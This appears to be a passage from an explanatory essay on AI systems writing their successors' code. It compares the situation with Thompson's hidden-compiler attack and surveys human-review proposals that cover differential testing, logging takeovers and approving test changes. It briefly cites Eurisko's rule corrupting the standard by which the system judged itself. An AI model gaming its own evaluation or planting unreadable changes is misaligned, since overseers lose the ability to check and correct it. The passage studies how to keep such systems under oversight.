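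A language model that writes its successor's code is in a similar position to Thompson's compiler. But the model's output is source code, so people can read it and may catch something planted there, whereas Thompson's change was only in the machine instructions. Wheeler's comparison also doesn't work for language models, because it relies on the fact that two compilers given the same source should produce programs that behave identically. Two language models asked for the same feature will usually write different programs, and both can be correct.

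A looser version of the idea could still work. The van's owners could ask a second company's model to write a route planner from the same specification, run both planners on the same addresses, and look closer if the results differ. Agreement between the planners would be weaker evidence than a bit-for-bit match, because the two models may have learned the same mistakes from similar data, and the test addresses may not include one that would reveal a fault.

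### AI-written code at the laboratories

AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI was writing much of the code there. He thought AI might be only a year or two from building its next generation by itself. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's training and manage its release. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

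These are the companies' own accounts, and readers can't tell from the share of code an AI wrote who chose the experiments or how closely anybody read the results. The accounts also describe something different from the designed agent MIRI had in mind. The successor here is a trained model, which isn't readable, so an engineer can check every line of the training code and still not know what the model will try to do. The companies already had that problem, and self-written code adds a second one.

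In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that developers should build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to running experiments, rather than aim for AI that improves itself alone. They want both sides to learn from the work, and they expect this approach to be faster as well as safer. People who help choose a change and design its test are more likely to understand it than people who receive a finished rewrite, and they keep some say over what the system is for.

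Working together doesn't guarantee this, though. If the AI produces code faster than its partners can read it, they may approve changes because the scores went up. Pu and colleagues say that reviewers must at least be able to find out what changed, see why the system accepted it, and undo it.

Luo and colleagues suggest using people's limited time where automatic checks are weakest: before a step that can't be reversed, when measures of success conflict, or when the system proposes to change a part that matters for safety. They also want records to show whether a person took control, corrected the system, checked a result or approved a change. Without this distinction, a company could report that people rarely have to take over while they spend more and more hours on the other three jobs.

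Approving changes to the tests protects the standard by which the system judges itself, which Eurisko's rule corrupted. Keeping the first program and retesting it preserves a version people understand. Neither arrangement keeps the newest code readable. To do that, people would have to reject some rewrites that pass every test, because nobody can follow them, and accept a slower or less capable system.
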